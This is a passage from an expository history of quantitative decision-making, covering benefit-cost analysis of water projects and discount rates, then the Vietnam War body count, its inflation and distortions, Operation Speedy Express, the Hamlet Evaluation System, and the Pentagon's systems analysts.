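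Gains to other businesses are harder to deal with. Farmers with more water grow more wheat, so a local miller may earn more, and so may the shops where his workers spend their wages. Analysts called these gains secondary benefits. Burkhead pointed out that nobody can say clearly how many rounds of such spending to include. If the miller's workers and machines would otherwise have produced something just as valuable in another valley, his extra profit is a gain to this valley but not to the country.

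### A discount rate for a limited budget

A dam costs money now and brings benefits for decades. An analyst needs a discount rate, r, to convert future dollars into present ones. A benefit of X dollars in t years is worth X ÷ (1 + r)<sup>t</sup> today. Federal agencies used different rates. To convert uneven future benefits into a yearly average, the Army engineers generally used 4 to 5 per cent and the Bureau of Reclamation 2½ per cent.

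An invented example shows how much this matters. A dam and a set of levees each cost $10 million. The dam brings benefits of $600,000 a year for 50 years, and the levees bring $1.4 million a year for ten years. Their present values, minus the cost, are as follows:

| Discount rate | Dam | Levees |
|---|---|---|
| 2½ per cent | $7.0 million | $2.3 million |
| 6 per cent | −$0.5 million | $0.3 million |

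At the lower rate both projects are worthwhile and the dam is much better. At the higher rate only the levees are worthwhile.

McKean wrote in his 1955 paper that the correct rate would depend on how capital was rationed to the government and its agencies. Like any other scarce resource, capital should be valued by what it could earn elsewhere. Suppose that an agency can borrow at 2½ per cent but has a fixed budget, and that it could spend the whole budget on projects that earn at least 6 per cent. The dam earns about 5.6 per cent, so building it would mean giving up a better project. The agency should therefore discount at 6 per cent, even though it can borrow at a lower rate.

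The choice of discount rate remained a problem. The Congressional Research Service report *Benefit-Cost Analysis and the Discount Rate* noted that the Corps removed inflation from its estimates of future benefits but used a discount rate that included it. By itself, this mismatch made long-term projects look worse than they were, but other features of the Corps's formula left the net effect unknown.

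### Effects without a price

McKean also looked outside water projects for government activities whose gains an analyst could estimate in dollars. In his 1958 book, he surveyed the federal budget for such activities and tried to estimate what the Forest Service would gain by doing more or less of its work. In *Evaluating Alternative Expenditure Programs*, McKean (1961) cited William Vogely's RAND study of public grazing land, whose estimates strongly suggested that extra spending on the grazing programme would bring an extremely low return.

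For most government programmes, however, McKean thought nobody could measure the gains in money. He recommended describing the gains in terms a decision-maker could judge, much as a car buyer learns more from what a car can do than from its chemical composition. The Air Force's budget for 1958 requested $3.84 billion for military personnel, including $161 million for food and $70 million for clothing, and gave the expected number of officers and enlisted men. A congressman could not tell from these figures whether the request was too large, because these people worked on every kind of mission.

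McKean proposed grouping spending by purpose instead, such as deterring an all-out war, and estimating what more or less spending on each purpose would achieve. The measures included the destruction American forces could inflict after being attacked first and the number of people who would survive an enemy attack. He thought these estimates could help officials without putting a dollar value on survivors' lives.

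The same method works for a flood-control project that saves lives. Suppose that engineers have designed two reservoirs with the following effects. (The figures are invented.)

| | Smaller reservoir | Larger reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Net money gain over ten years | $3 million | $2 million |
| Deaths prevented over ten years | 2 | 7 |

The larger reservoir prevents five more deaths but yields $1 million less, or $200,000 per additional death prevented. An official who thinks that preventing a death is worth more than this should choose it. He can see what his choice implies without naming an exact value for a life. An analyst who leaves out the second row will recommend the smaller reservoir, in effect giving the extra lives no value. An analyst who adds $100,000 per life to the benefits will also recommend the smaller one, but the official will see only a total and may not realize that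 the analyst has chosen the value of a life for him.

### Who gains

A sum of money also leaves out who receives it. Suppose one irrigation scheme would bring $3 million a year to a few large landowners, and another would bring $2.5 million a year to several hundred small farmers. Each would cost taxpayers $2 million a year. The first has the larger net gain, $1 million compared with $500,000. But an official who thinks a dollar matters more than 1.2 times as much to a small farmer as to a large landowner should prefer the second.

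The political scientist Arthur Maass argued in 1966 that a benefit has meaning only in relation to an objective (quoted in The Old Canard's *There is no such thing as a secondary benefit*, 2014). In his view, what analysts called secondary benefits were benefits to objectives other than efficiency, such as redistributing income. If the government has several objectives, he saw no good reason to treat the efficiency benefits as primary. On this view, an analyst who excludes the miller's profit as a transfer between valleys is correct about efficiency but may have left out the reason Congress wanted the project.

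Bromley (1990), in *The Ideology of Efficiency*, went further and attacked the standard test of economic efficiency. A policy passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do. Bromley argued that such tests are inconsistent within economic theory and do not match what public officials want from economists. If he is right, the money total is not a neutral starting point to which officials can add their own values.

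McKean's answer was to show effects such as lives saved and the distribution of gains beside the money figure. An official who cares about small farmers and one who does not can then use the same estimates and reach different decisions. McKean wrote in his 1961 chapter that no analysis could identify a programme size that was right for every congressman and voter.

This answers Maass's objection better than Bromley's, because officials can see how each option serves each objective. They still depend on the analyst to choose which effects to show, and a single dollar total is easier to compare and quote than a list of lives, incomes and places. Economists who include distribution in the total have a different problem. Banzhaf, in *Distribution and Disputation*, says benefit-cost analysts risk either losing their credibility as value-free scientists or becoming irrelevant to urgent public questions.

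Separate figures are also of little use if the decision rule leaves them out. The 1936 Act counted benefits to anyone, so Congress had decided before any economist calculated a ratio that a dollar to a large landowner would count as much as a dollar to a small farmer.

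## The body count in Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam could not measure their gains in money or territory. From 1965 they relied heavily on the body count, the reported number of enemy dead. The best-known complaint about the count is that many officers exaggerated it, as they did, but even an honest count would have been a poor guide to whether the United States was winning.

### Why commanders counted the dead

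In Normandy in 1944, an Allied general could tell from a map whether his army was advancing. Even when the Allies got stuck among the hedgerows, they could measure their progress toward Germany by counting the hedgerows they had taken. In *No Sure Victory*, the Army officer and historian Gregory Daddis (2009) contrasts this campaign with Vietnam, where taking ground meant little.

The United States was trying to keep the South Vietnamese government in power, and that government already claimed all of South Vietnam. The two allies were fighting both the Viet Cong, who were southern insurgents with a political organization in the villages, and regular units of the North Vietnamese army. An American battalion could clear a stretch of jungle, but the enemy could come back when the battalion left.

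The Americans had met a similar problem in Korea, which *Body counts and "success" in the Vietnam and Korean Wars* (Gartner and Myers, 1994) compares with Vietnam. Korea is a useful comparison because the same army fought two kinds of war there. At first the armies moved up and down the peninsula, and anyone could follow their progress on a map. From spring 1951 the front hardly moved, and according to History News Network, the body count dates from this stalemate.

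The timing suggests that commanders turn to counting the dead when they can no longer judge a war by territory. If so, Robert McNamara's enthusiasm for statistics as Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968 can only partly explain the use of body counts in Vietnam.

### The crossover point

General William Westmoreland ran the American war through his headquarters, Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV). In February 1966 he met President Johnson in Honolulu and received six goals for the year. They included bringing another 235,000 people under government protection and opening 20 per cent more of the important roads and railways. Westmoreland put first the goal of inflicting losses on enemy forces as fast as they could put men into the field.

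The point at which losses overtook replacements became known as the crossover point. If the enemy begins a month with S troops, gains R and loses L, he ends it with

S + R − L.

Suppose the enemy has 250,000 troops, gains 10,000 a month and loses 8,000 (the figures are invented). Their force grows by 2,000 a month. If the Americans raise their losses to 12,000, it shrinks by 2,000 a month instead. But if the enemy can add 13,000 a month when needed, they can replace everyone they lose. To keep the force shrinking, the Americans had to inflict monthly losses greater than the most troops the enemy could add, and they could not observe that maximum.

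Moïse explains in *The War in Numbers* that commanders put so much hope in this strategy of attrition because Washington never let them launch a large ground invasion of North Vietnam or Laos. They tried instead to wear down the communist forces inside South Vietnam. If those forces shrank until they plainly could not win, their leaders might give up.

Westmoreland also had a defensive reason. He compared the guerrillas and political organizers to termites eating the foundations of a house, and the large regular units to "bully boys" waiting nearby with crowbars. He thought South Vietnamese forces could deal with the guerrillas and organizers only if the Americans kept the regular units away.

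The war's political aim was a South Vietnamese government that could survive. To treat a high body count as progress towards that aim, a commander had to make five assumptions:

1. The people his soldiers reported as dead enemy troops really were dead enemy troops.
2. Their number was a good guide to the enemy's total losses.
3. Those losses were more than the enemy could replace.
4. As the enemy's units shrank, either the government gained control of the villages or the communist leaders gave up.
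5. The government ended up stronger, even after allowing for the damage done by the fighting.

### How soldiers made a count

In 1966, MACV required an actual count of bodies for a confirmed kill. Soldiers could include males of fighting age and anyone else known to have carried arms. The rule did not clearly require a man of fighting age to have been armed, so an officer could follow it and still count an unarmed farmer. Units were not supposed to report probable kills, and observers in aircraft were supposed to apply the same standard as soldiers on the ground.

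Soldiers seldom marked the bodies they had counted, so a second unit could count them again. Artillery and napalm often left remains that nobody could count, and Daddis reports that officers sometimes accepted canteens in place of bodies. After a battle at Lo Khe in March 1966, the 1st Infantry Division reported 199 enemy killed and estimated another 300 from the air. Such estimates soon entered MACV's records alongside physical counts, and few people asked which numbers were estimated.

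A body count could also increase as it moved up the chain of command. In late 1965, at the end of a nine-day siege of a Special Forces camp at Pleiku, MACV's chief of staff wanted a body count for a briefing. The camp's commander, Major Charles Beckwith, replied that his men had not yet left the camp and that he would not give a figure until he could count the bodies. By the time he reported 40, officials in Saigon had announced five times as many.

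MACV then used the count to estimate the enemy's other losses. According to Moïse, it assumed that for every 100 known dead, another 28 enemy soldiers had died of wounds after leaving the battlefield or were permanently disabled. By 1967 it had raised this to 35. Any error in the count therefore grew. At the 1967 rate, if a battalion reported 100 dead but had invented 40 of them, MACV would record 135 losses instead of 81, an overstatement of 54.

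### What rewarded a high number

These errors would matter less if they were as likely to make the count too low as too high. But the officers who reported the numbers were judged by them, and a low number could hurt their chances of promotion.

Senior officials and commanders pressed units for high body counts. In October 1966 McNamara visited a division and expressed displeasure that its body count was lower than another unit's. One divisional commander told his subordinates that a unit that fought and got no body count was generally not pushing as it should. Most officers also served in Vietnam for only a year and wanted to show an improvement before they left. An officer could spend that year winning the trust of a few villages and have no number to report.

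The 25th Infantry Division ran a contest among its platoons called "Best of the Pack". Daddis gives the scoring:

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Each "possible body count" | 10 |
| Each crew-served weapon captured, such as a machine gun | 100 |
| Each tactical radio captured | 200 |
| Each American soldier killed | −500 |

Under these rules, a platoon that lost a man could make up the points with 50 "possible" bodies, which were much easier to claim than five machine guns. A platoon that kept its area quiet for a month, with nobody killed on either side, would score zero.

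Some commanders disliked the body count. General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Division for part of the war, told an interviewer quoted by HistoryNet that he did not know his division's body count and did not much care. But an officer could feel pressure to report high numbers without being ordered to. Colonel Donald Siebert, who commanded a brigade in the 9th Infantry Division, recalled that his general did not stress body counts. When his brigade reported low numbers, Siebert still worried that his battalions were too cautious or his intelligence was poor. After a thorough review, he concluded that the battalions were providing local security, as they were supposed to, and that the enemy was avoiding them.

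Other officers found it easiest to make up a number. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, had led a battalion in Vietnam. He recalled that superiors would radio after a battle to ask for the body count and, when he said he did not know, tell him to make one up. Eventually he would say 250 to get rid of them. The count had become an example of what is now called Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people use it as a target.

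### What the generals said afterwards

Douglas Kinnard, a retired Army brigadier general, tried to find out how common such reporting had been. According to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, he sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held command in South Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. Daddis dates the survey to 1974. The bookseller World of Books says that 67 per cent of the generals (about 116) completed it and that Kinnard interviewed 20 of them.

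Sixty-one per cent of the generals said the body count was "often inflated", according to a review on Old Hickory's Weblog (2007). In answer to a different question, 55 per cent called the kill ratio (enemy dead per American killed) a misleading way to estimate progress. A general could trust the counts and still think the ratio was a poor measure of progress, so the second answer concerns a problem that more accurate reporting would not have fixed.

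The generals were more divided about the strategy. Thirty-eight per cent called "search and destroy", hunting enemy units to kill them, a sound concept. Another 26 per cent thought it had been sound at first but not later, and 32 per cent thought it unsound.

Some of them added comments, which History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes. One wrote that "many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief", meaning their removal from command. Another said he once had a division commander whose reports he never believed.

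A third of the generals did not reply, and those who did gave their opinions after a defeat, when some may have wanted to blame other people. "Often inflated" also does not indicate whether a typical report was 10 per cent too high or three times too high. But these men had run the system and built careers in it, so they also had reasons to defend it.

Junior officers were harsher about the body count. A 1970 Army study of professionalism surveyed some of them, and *Vietnam War body count controversy*, an online encyclopedia article, quotes from its results. Officers described being given quotas and sent out to recount until they had enough bodies. Young combat officers usually responded that nobody in the field believed the count.

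### Operation Speedy Express

The number of captured weapons was a rough check on the body count, because a unit could invent a death over the radio but could be asked to show a rifle it claimed to have captured. In December 1968 Major General Julian Ewell's 9th Infantry Division began Operation Speedy Express in the crowded Mekong Delta, with support from helicopter gunships and B-52s. By the time it ended in May 1969, the Army had claimed 10,899 enemy dead and lost 267 Americans, according to Type Investigations (2008), but the division had captured only 748 weapons.

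That is about 41 reported dead for each American killed, and nearly 15 for each weapon. A book excerpt on Bookmate gives the kill ratio as 24 to 1 in the first month, 68 to 1 in March and 134 to 1 in April. In the first quarter of 1969, the division's ratio was twice that of the next highest American division. By April it accounted for a third of the enemy dead reported by the eight divisions the Pentagon was comparing.

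Ewell defended the use of body counts. He and Ira Hunt, his co-author on a history of the division's operations, credited changes in its methods with greatly increasing its combat power that winter. A unit can also have innocent reasons for capturing few weapons. A helicopter crew that shoots an armed man cannot pick up his rifle, and his companions may carry it away. But aircraft and artillery supported other divisions too, and David Hackworth, one of Ewell's battalion commanders, said the 9th had the lowest ratio in Vietnam of captured weapons to enemy killed.

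Hackworth's explanation was that many innocent civilians died because Ewell and Hunt were determined to have the highest count in the country. Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopedia that quotes him, also reports that the Army's inspector general put the number of civilians killed at 5,000 or more. If 5,000 of the reported dead were civilians, the division killed at most about 5,900 enemy soldiers, still nearly eight for each weapon. The number of enemy soldiers killed could be higher if soldiers left some of the civilian dead out of the count.

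Soldiers could raise the body count by reporting kills that never happened, which misled headquarters but did not directly harm villagers. They could also raise it by shooting a farmer and reporting him as Viet Cong, which killed someone the government needed on its side. The division with the highest body count may also have done the most damage to the purpose of the war.

### The case for counting

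Commanders who defended the count said they had no alternative. Westmoreland's chief intelligence officer pointed out that nobody could calculate the rate of attrition without counting bodies. General William DePuy, who commanded the 1st Infantry Division, called it a gruesome way of accounting but saw no other way to track progress. They were right that the strategy required estimates of enemy losses, but MACV could have collected them without ranking divisions by them, which would have given officers less reason to lie.

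The enemy's losses were also very large. The United States claimed that 851,000 communist soldiers died from hostile action between 1965 and 1972. The Vietnamese government has since said that communist forces had 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing over the whole war. Moïse finds the two claims broadly compatible, although he notes that the Vietnamese numbers are so round that they are probably rough estimates. The Vietnamese figures cover a longer period, so they are only a loose check on the American total.

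Moïse thinks that officers exaggerated the body counts wildly, but that uncounted deaths at least roughly offset the invented ones. He believes fewer than half of the communist dead fell where American or South Vietnamese troops could count them. Bombs and shells killed people whose bodies nobody inspected, disease killed others, and survivors often carried off their dead.

War on the Rocks also defends the totals, but for a different reason. It estimates that the American figures were wrong by no more than 15 or 20 per cent. It argues that the largest share of the count came from artillery and bombing, where assessments were more cautious than those of infantry patrols. Daddis is less confident about those assessments because he found that MACV accepted many estimates at face value.

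Even if overcounts and undercounts roughly cancelled out in the national total, MACV could not safely use individual reports to decide which tactics to copy or which officers to reward. Suppose that soldiers in one district kill 100 of the enemy and report 300, while bombers in another kill 200 and nobody counts them. The total of 300 is correct, but a general who compares the districts will promote the officer who lied and conclude that the bombing achieved nothing.

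### What an accurate count would have missed

To know whether losses had passed the crossover point, MACV also needed to know how many troops the enemy had and how many it could add. MACV was badly wrong about how many the enemy had. Its figure for irregular forces (guerrillas and village militia) stayed at exactly 112,760 from May 1966 until October 1967. Moïse says these numbers rested on so little study that they did not deserve to be called guesses.

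In 1967 better estimates by intelligence analysts suggested that enemy strength was well over 400,000 people in all categories. The official total, already released to the press, was 297,000. Westmoreland blocked the increase because he feared how the press, Congress and the president would react. In October MACV removed the militias and political organizers from the total, which cut it by nearly 60,000, from 295,840 to 235,852. Militiamen who were killed could presumably still be included in the body count, although MACV no longer counted them as part of the force it was trying to shrink.

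MACV underestimated regular troops too. When the communists launched the Tet Offensive, a nationwide attack, at the end of January 1968, MACV's official figure for North Vietnamese troops in the South was 55,744. By July it had raised its estimate for January to 93,501, or 68 per cent more.

The enemy's replacements also rose as the Americans inflicted more losses. In August 1966, after more than half a year of search-and-destroy operations, MACV estimated enemy strength at 282,000 troops, about 52,000 more than in January. Some of the increase may have come from older units that intelligence officers had only just found. But Admiral U.S. Grant Sharp, Westmoreland's superior in the Pacific, concluded that the enemy was expanding its forces despite its losses and that the attrition goal would not be met that year.

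The enemy could also limit its losses by stopping its attacks and withdrawing when it was losing too many men. One Army report found that the enemy had started 88 per cent of the fights with American forces, nearly half of them as ambushes. Its casualties therefore depended partly on how much it wanted to fight that month, so a rising body count could result from better American tactics or from a decision in Hanoi to attack more often. A low count was just as hard to interpret, because the enemy might be avoiding a fight, as Siebert concluded in his brigade's area.

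Attrition could still have worked if heavy losses had persuaded North Vietnam's leaders to give up. In *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, the political scientist John Mueller found that the communists accepted military losses almost unprecedented in modern history relative to their population. American strategists had assumed, based partly on past wars, that such losses would break an enemy. The communists kept fighting despite them, so the large totals that support the accuracy of the count are also evidence against the strategy.

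Killing enemy troops did not necessarily win the villages. In Operation Attleboro, in autumn 1966, 21 American and South Vietnamese infantry battalions fought the Viet Cong's 9th Division near the Cambodian border. They reported inflicting 1,016 casualties, and DePuy was extremely satisfied. After the first week of November, the Viet Cong declined to fight and moved closer to their bases in Cambodia. The Viet Cong returned when DePuy's troops left, and they still had their political organization in the villages.

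MACV's own report for June 1966 shows that search-and-destroy operations dominated the month, but the share of the population living in secure areas rose by only 0.1 per cent. Daddis puts this increase at about 15,700 people, compared with the Honolulu goal of 235,000 for the year.

The fighting also weakened the South Vietnamese government in ways the body count did not measure. Firepower destroyed farms and villages, turned thousands of people into refugees and helped the Viet Cong recruit. The Marine general Victor Krulak warned McNamara that if killing the enemy meant devastating friendly areas, the Americans might do more harm than good. In Hitch's terms, the refugees were a spillover, because the South Vietnamese government had to deal with them while the battalion that called in the artillery got credit for the bodies.

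A measure can do harm even when everyone reports it accurately. In 1964 American advisers began to judge the South Vietnamese navy's coastal patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched each month. The patrols moved to waters crowded with fishermen, where they could search many boats quickly, and spent less time where they were more likely to find the Viet Cong.

### Too many measures

Daddis rejects the common view that the body count was the Army's only measure. MACV's monthly progress reports also covered roads, air strikes, weapons losses, hamlet defences and much else. A briefing in November 1966 gave the number of leaflets dropped on South Vietnam as 167 million. Daddis argues that the staff collected far more figures than they analysed and rarely connected them to the aims of the war. The military historian Conrad Crane (2012), in a review of *No Sure Victory*, agrees that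 the system wrongly counted effort as progress. The leaflet figure, for example, measured American effort but not whether the leaflets persuaded anyone to change sides.

This corrects the popular account, but the body count was still important. Daddis himself says that figures for enemy killed mattered most in 1966. If a headquarters uses many measures but promotes officers based on one of them, the officers will pay attention to that one.

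He also separates a unit's effectiveness in battle from its progress in the war. He thinks the body count was probably an appropriate measure for a brigade fighting North Vietnamese regiments in the Central Highlands, but it was of little use for a unit trying to free a village in the Mekong Delta from Viet Cong influence. Hitch and McKean had warned that there was no all-purpose criterion, yet MACV combined the counts from these different kinds of war into one total.

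In *Embracing the Fog of War*, RAND researcher Connable (2012) examined how headquarters in Vietnam and Afghanistan used centralized, quantitative assessments to judge their campaigns. He concluded that military assessment relied too heavily on aggregated numbers, and he proposed assessments that keep the local context. Two districts with 50 enemy dead each would look the same in a table, even if one had just defeated an invading regiment and the other had just lost the support of its farmers.

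Local evidence of this kind was available during the war. At a RAND symposium in June 1966, Major Robert Osborn, who had served in Quang Ngai province, suggested watching whether villagers warned soldiers about mines on the road. A villager who did so took a risk to help the government's side. Other researchers that year proposed looking at tax collection, trade and purchases of rice land, since people are unlikely to buy land they expect to lose. These signs were closer to the war's political aim than a body count, but they were harder to collect and compare. If MACV had promoted officers for villagers' warnings, officers might also have begun to exaggerate how many they received.

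### The Hamlet Evaluation System

In 1967 the Americans introduced a broader measure, the Hamlet Evaluation System, which was supposed to rate every hamlet in South Vietnam on security and on social and economic conditions. An A meant that the government had almost eliminated the Viet Cong and was providing services such as schools and health care. B and C meant reasonably secure government control. In D and E hamlets the Viet Cong were strong, at least at night, and a final category was for hamlets they controlled outright. The following shares are calculated from Moïse's figures for the number of hamlets in each category.

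| Date | Hamlets rated A, B or C | Hamlets rated A |
|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 40% | 1.3% |
| January 1968 | 45% | 2.0% |
| May 1968 | 40% | 1.5% |
| January 1969 | 60% | 2.3% |
| January 1970 | 81% | 3.9% |

The ratings fell after the Tet Offensive and then rose quickly, which fits what Moïse believes happened in the countryside. He thinks they were probably more realistic than either the body count or MACV's estimates of enemy strength. But Vietnamese and American officers could influence the ratings for their own areas, and their careers were likely to go better if those areas seemed to be improving. He considers this by far the most important source of error.

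Officials also might not list a hamlet if the Viet Cong controlled it completely, so the places where the government was weakest could be left out of the calculation. Some listed hamlets had no rating, often because nobody had evaluated them. There were 1,668 unrated hamlets in January 1969. If none of them was under reasonable government control, the share of secure hamlets that month was 53 per cent rather than 60.

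The system also reported the population in each category, and the Americans could improve this measure without gaining any hamlets. Bombing and shelling drove almost everyone out of some areas that the Viet Cong held. When those people fled to a town or hamlet under government control, the share of the population in secure areas went up, whatever they now thought of the government.

The share of hamlets rated C or better rose partly because of a policy called "fast-and-thin" pacification. Officials prioritized establishing at least superficial control in as many hamlets as possible over strengthening the government where it already had some control. By January 1970, four-fifths of the rated hamlets counted as reasonably secure, but fewer than one in 25 had reached category A.

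## McNamara's analysts and the body count

RAND's methods reached the Pentagon in 1961, when Hitch became McNamara's comptroller. Hitch's staff used them mainly to plan future forces and budgets, although the body count in Vietnam is popularly attributed to RAND and the economists McNamara hired, who believed in measurement. When some of the Pentagon's analysts later studied the war, they found a serious flaw in the strategy that the body count served.

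### What Hitch brought to the Pentagon

One of Hitch's first recruits was Alain Enthoven, an economist who had worked under him at RAND. In *Oral History Transcript*, Enthoven (1968) recalled that RAND's studies had seemed to end up in the files without anybody acting on them. He led systems analysis in Hitch's office from 1961, and in 1965 he became an assistant secretary with his own Systems Analysis office.

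Hitch's main reform was program budgeting. The old defence budget divided spending into the categories that McKean had criticized, such as personnel and procurement. Hitch's staff kept those categories but also totalled the spending on each mission, such as nuclear retaliation or the air defence of North America.

Before this, according to Enthoven, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended forces to the Secretary of Defense without giving their cost, and budget officials recommended spending without saying what forces it would buy. Under the new system, the secretary saw the cost of the Chiefs' forces, what the officials' budget would buy, and several options in between. In 1968 the Chiefs agreed on forces that would have cost $110 billion, compared with the nearly $80 billion the department had requested from Congress the year before.

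The staff also carried out cost-effectiveness studies to find the most effective force for a given budget or the cheapest way to reach a given objective. Enthoven described one result in a mid-1980s interview with American Heritage, *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*. Air Force generals wanted the B-70, a bomber that would fly higher, faster and farther than earlier ones. Those were good measures when fighter planes were the main threat to bombers. Enthoven and his colleagues, relying on RAND's studies of air power, cared more about whether a weapon could survive a Soviet attack and strike back. The B-70s would be concentrated at a few bases that missiles could destroy, so the analysts preferred missiles on submarines or in scattered underground silos.

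Like Hitch in 1956, Enthoven thought it more realistic to use such studies to identify bad answers than to find the best one, and he described his goal as avoiding "disaster and gross waste". When his office and the Army disagreed over whether to defend American cities against missiles, McNamara had Enthoven and the Secretary of the Army go through both sets of calculations. They found that most of the disputed points hardly affected the result. The Soviet reaction to the defences mattered a great deal, but people had paid little attention to it.

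### A small part in running the war

Enthoven said in 1968 that his work was always about future forces and strategy, so he lived "several years in the future". He had some Vietnam duties, such as flying to Hawaii about once a month for a time to check that the United States was producing enough bombs. But he did not choose operations or decide how commanders should measure them.

*How much is enough?*, Enthoven and Smith's 1971 book on the McNamara years, devotes one of its nine chapters to managing defence in wartime. They argued that the Vietnam War had suffered from too little systematic analysis rather than too much. Enthoven told American Heritage that General Westmoreland did not think he needed hard scientific analysis of which operations worked. Enthoven compared him to surgeons who avoid careful evaluation because it might show that their operations are ineffective.

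Enthoven had an obvious interest in distancing his office from a lost war, but the dates support him. Westmoreland received his attrition goal in February 1966, and the office did not begin publishing regular analysis of the war until January 1967, when it started the *Southeast Asia Analysis Report*. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) collects every article from the report's 50 issues.

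The analysts could influence officials but had no authority to give orders to generals. Their office sent about 350 copies of each issue to recipients including the armed services, the White House, the CIA and headquarters in Saigon. Each issue carried a notice on its first page that the report was unofficial and did not necessarily give the Secretary of Defense's views. The editors asked for rebuttals and printed them. In 1968, 52 of the 55 recipients who answered a questionnaire called the report useful, but some readers worried that its wide circulation implied the secretary's approval.

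### Who decided when to fight

In May 1967 the *Report* examined whether American troops could force heavy losses on an enemy who did not want to fight. The analysts used detailed accounts to sort 56 firefights from 1966, each involving at least a platoon, by how they began.

| How the fight began | Fights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy attacked American troops as they landed | 7 | 12.5% |
| Enemy attacked an American defensive position | 17 | 30.4% |
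| Enemy ambushed or encircled a moving American unit | 13 | 23.2% |
| Moving American unit was surprised by a dug-in enemy | 7 | 12.5% |
| American unit attacked a dug-in enemy it knew about | 3 | 5.4% |
| American unit ambushed the enemy | 5 | 8.9% |
| Both sides met by chance | 4 | 7.1% |

The enemy had the advantage of surprise in the first four groups, which contain 44 of the 56 fights (79 per cent). Writers may have preferred to describe dramatic battles, so the sample could exaggerate how often Americans walked into ambushes. But the Army's own report on who started the fighting reached a similar conclusion from different battles.

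The analysts also reviewed reports on 77 operations, in which commanders claimed 9,458 enemy casualties but explained how only 3,600 of them had happened. The analysts set aside 385 of these 3,600 that came from causes such as air strikes, artillery and mines, and found that 62 per cent of the rest occurred in fights the enemy had sought.

This undermined the strategy of attrition. If the enemy's losses came mostly from fights it had chosen, it could keep them below the crossover point by attacking less often, no matter how many battalions the Americans sent out.

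In September 1968 the office tested this idea with monthly figures from January 1966 to June 1968. Deaths on both sides should have risen and fallen with allied operations if the Americans and their allies controlled the pace of the war, and with enemy attacks if the enemy did. Enemy attacks accounted statistically for 84 per cent of the variation in enemy deaths and 87 per cent of the variation in American deaths. The number of large allied operations accounted for almost none of the variation in enemy deaths, though the number of days allied battalions spent on operations accounted for 39 per cent.

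The analysts' equation associated each large enemy attack with 206 enemy deaths and each small one with 30. Suppose that the enemy was losing 3,500 more troops a month than it could replace. By the equation, it could close the gap by making ten fewer large attacks and 50 fewer small ones, which would save

10 × 206 + 50 × 30 = 3,560 troops.

The analysts added that the communists had enough manpower to fight for at least three more years, even at the loss rates of early 1968, when the Tet Offensive took place.

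The Army staff objected that the two measures were not comparable, because an allied operation counted once no matter how many times it met the enemy, while the enemy's attacks were counted one by one. The staff also argued that an army that uses its initiative mainly to avoid battle is not dominating the battlefield. The analysts replied that this was true of a war like Korea, but that the communists in Vietnam were trying to outlast the Americans and only had to keep their losses bearable.

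The objection about counting was a good one. A few months of very heavy fighting, as during Tet, can also produce a strong correlation, and the pattern did not hold in one of the country's four military zones. The analysts called the statistics tentative. Separate accounts of individual battles supported the same conclusion, which strengthened their case.

### Who was responsible

People who blame McNamara can point to his visit to a division in 1966, when he complained that its body count was lower than another unit's. A commander who heard that from the Secretary of Defense would have had little reason to think it was safe to report an honest low number. McNamara's liking for figures also predated his connection with RAND. Air & Space Forces Magazine traces it to his service with the wartime Army Air Forces, where he made his name for his "masterful use of arithmetic".

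McNamara did not invent the body count, which the Army had already used in Korea. In Vietnam, Westmoreland's headquarters, MACV, wrote the rules for counting.

McNamara defended the count in his 1995 memoir, *In Retrospect*. He wrote that the Pentagon counted bodies because Westmoreland was trying to reach the crossover point, and that one ought to count deaths in a war of attrition. He conceded that the reports were often misleading. He did not explain there why he compared divisions by their body counts. He also gave Westmoreland too much responsibility for the strategy, since Westmoreland had received the attrition goal at a meeting with President Johnson.

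A third view is that the civilians and the generals both trusted numbers too much. The Systems Analysis office's own work supports this. Its study of the 77 operations and much of its other research used body counts to measure enemy losses. A 1968 article in the *Report* judged the improvement of South Vietnamese forces largely by how many of the enemy they had killed, and converted the result into an equivalent number of American units. The Army staff objected that enemy dead were "not a true measure" of a force's overall effectiveness, and that the article had ignored the forces' missions and their own losses.

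The generals chose the measure, McNamara made it riskier to report a low number, and his analysts used the results even while they criticized the strategy. RAND's theory is harder to blame, because the body count would have failed McKean's check for consistency with higher aims. RAND probably did add to the prestige of figures, and after 1961 an officer who wanted something from the Pentagon had good reason to bring them.

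### The "McNamara fallacy"

The social researcher Daniel Yankelovich attached McNamara's name to this kind of mistake. He described four steps: measuring whatever is easy to measure, disregarding what is hard to measure, presuming it is unimportant, and finally saying it does not exist.

Writers often date the passage to 1972, but it seems to be a year older. Stimpunks' *McNamara Fallacy* gives the source as "Interpreting the New Life Styles", an article by Yankelovich in *Sales Management* in 1971. Vibe Agent Making's *The McNamara Fallacy* traces it to a 1971 speech he gave to the Sales Executives Club of New York, which *Corporate Priorities* published in 1972. Neither website is a strong authority, but the two accounts are compatible if the speech appeared in print more than once. In both, Yankelovich was addressing people in business rather than generals. In the version Stimpunks quotes,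 he warned against applying the "McNamara discipline" too literally, which is a narrower criticism than the later name suggests.

Yankelovich's four steps fit Vietnam only in part. Commanders gave too little weight to the loyalty of villagers, which was hard to measure. But the Hamlet Evaluation System was an attempt to measure government control of the villages, and enemy dead were not easy to count. The steps also leave out lying. A manager who follows all four may still have accurate figures for what he measures, while MACV's figures were often inaccurate.

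### When subordinates change the figures

Hitch and McKean also wrote mainly about analysts who choose a bad test and much less about subordinates who falsify the results. In McKean's example, a foreman cuts the number of rejected parts by slowing down the work. This hurts the firm, but the drop in rejects is real, whereas an officer who adds 40 invented bodies to his count changes only the report.

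In symbols, let c be what a unit achieved by the official criterion and e the amount by which it exaggerates. Headquarters sees only the reported figure,

r = c + e.

McKean's checks test whether a criterion agrees with the organization's aims. Even if a criterion passed them all, headquarters would rank two units wrongly if the worse one exaggerated enough to make up the difference. If every unit exaggerated by the same amount, the ranking would be right but the total would be too high, which matters when a general is comparing enemy losses with enemy replacements.

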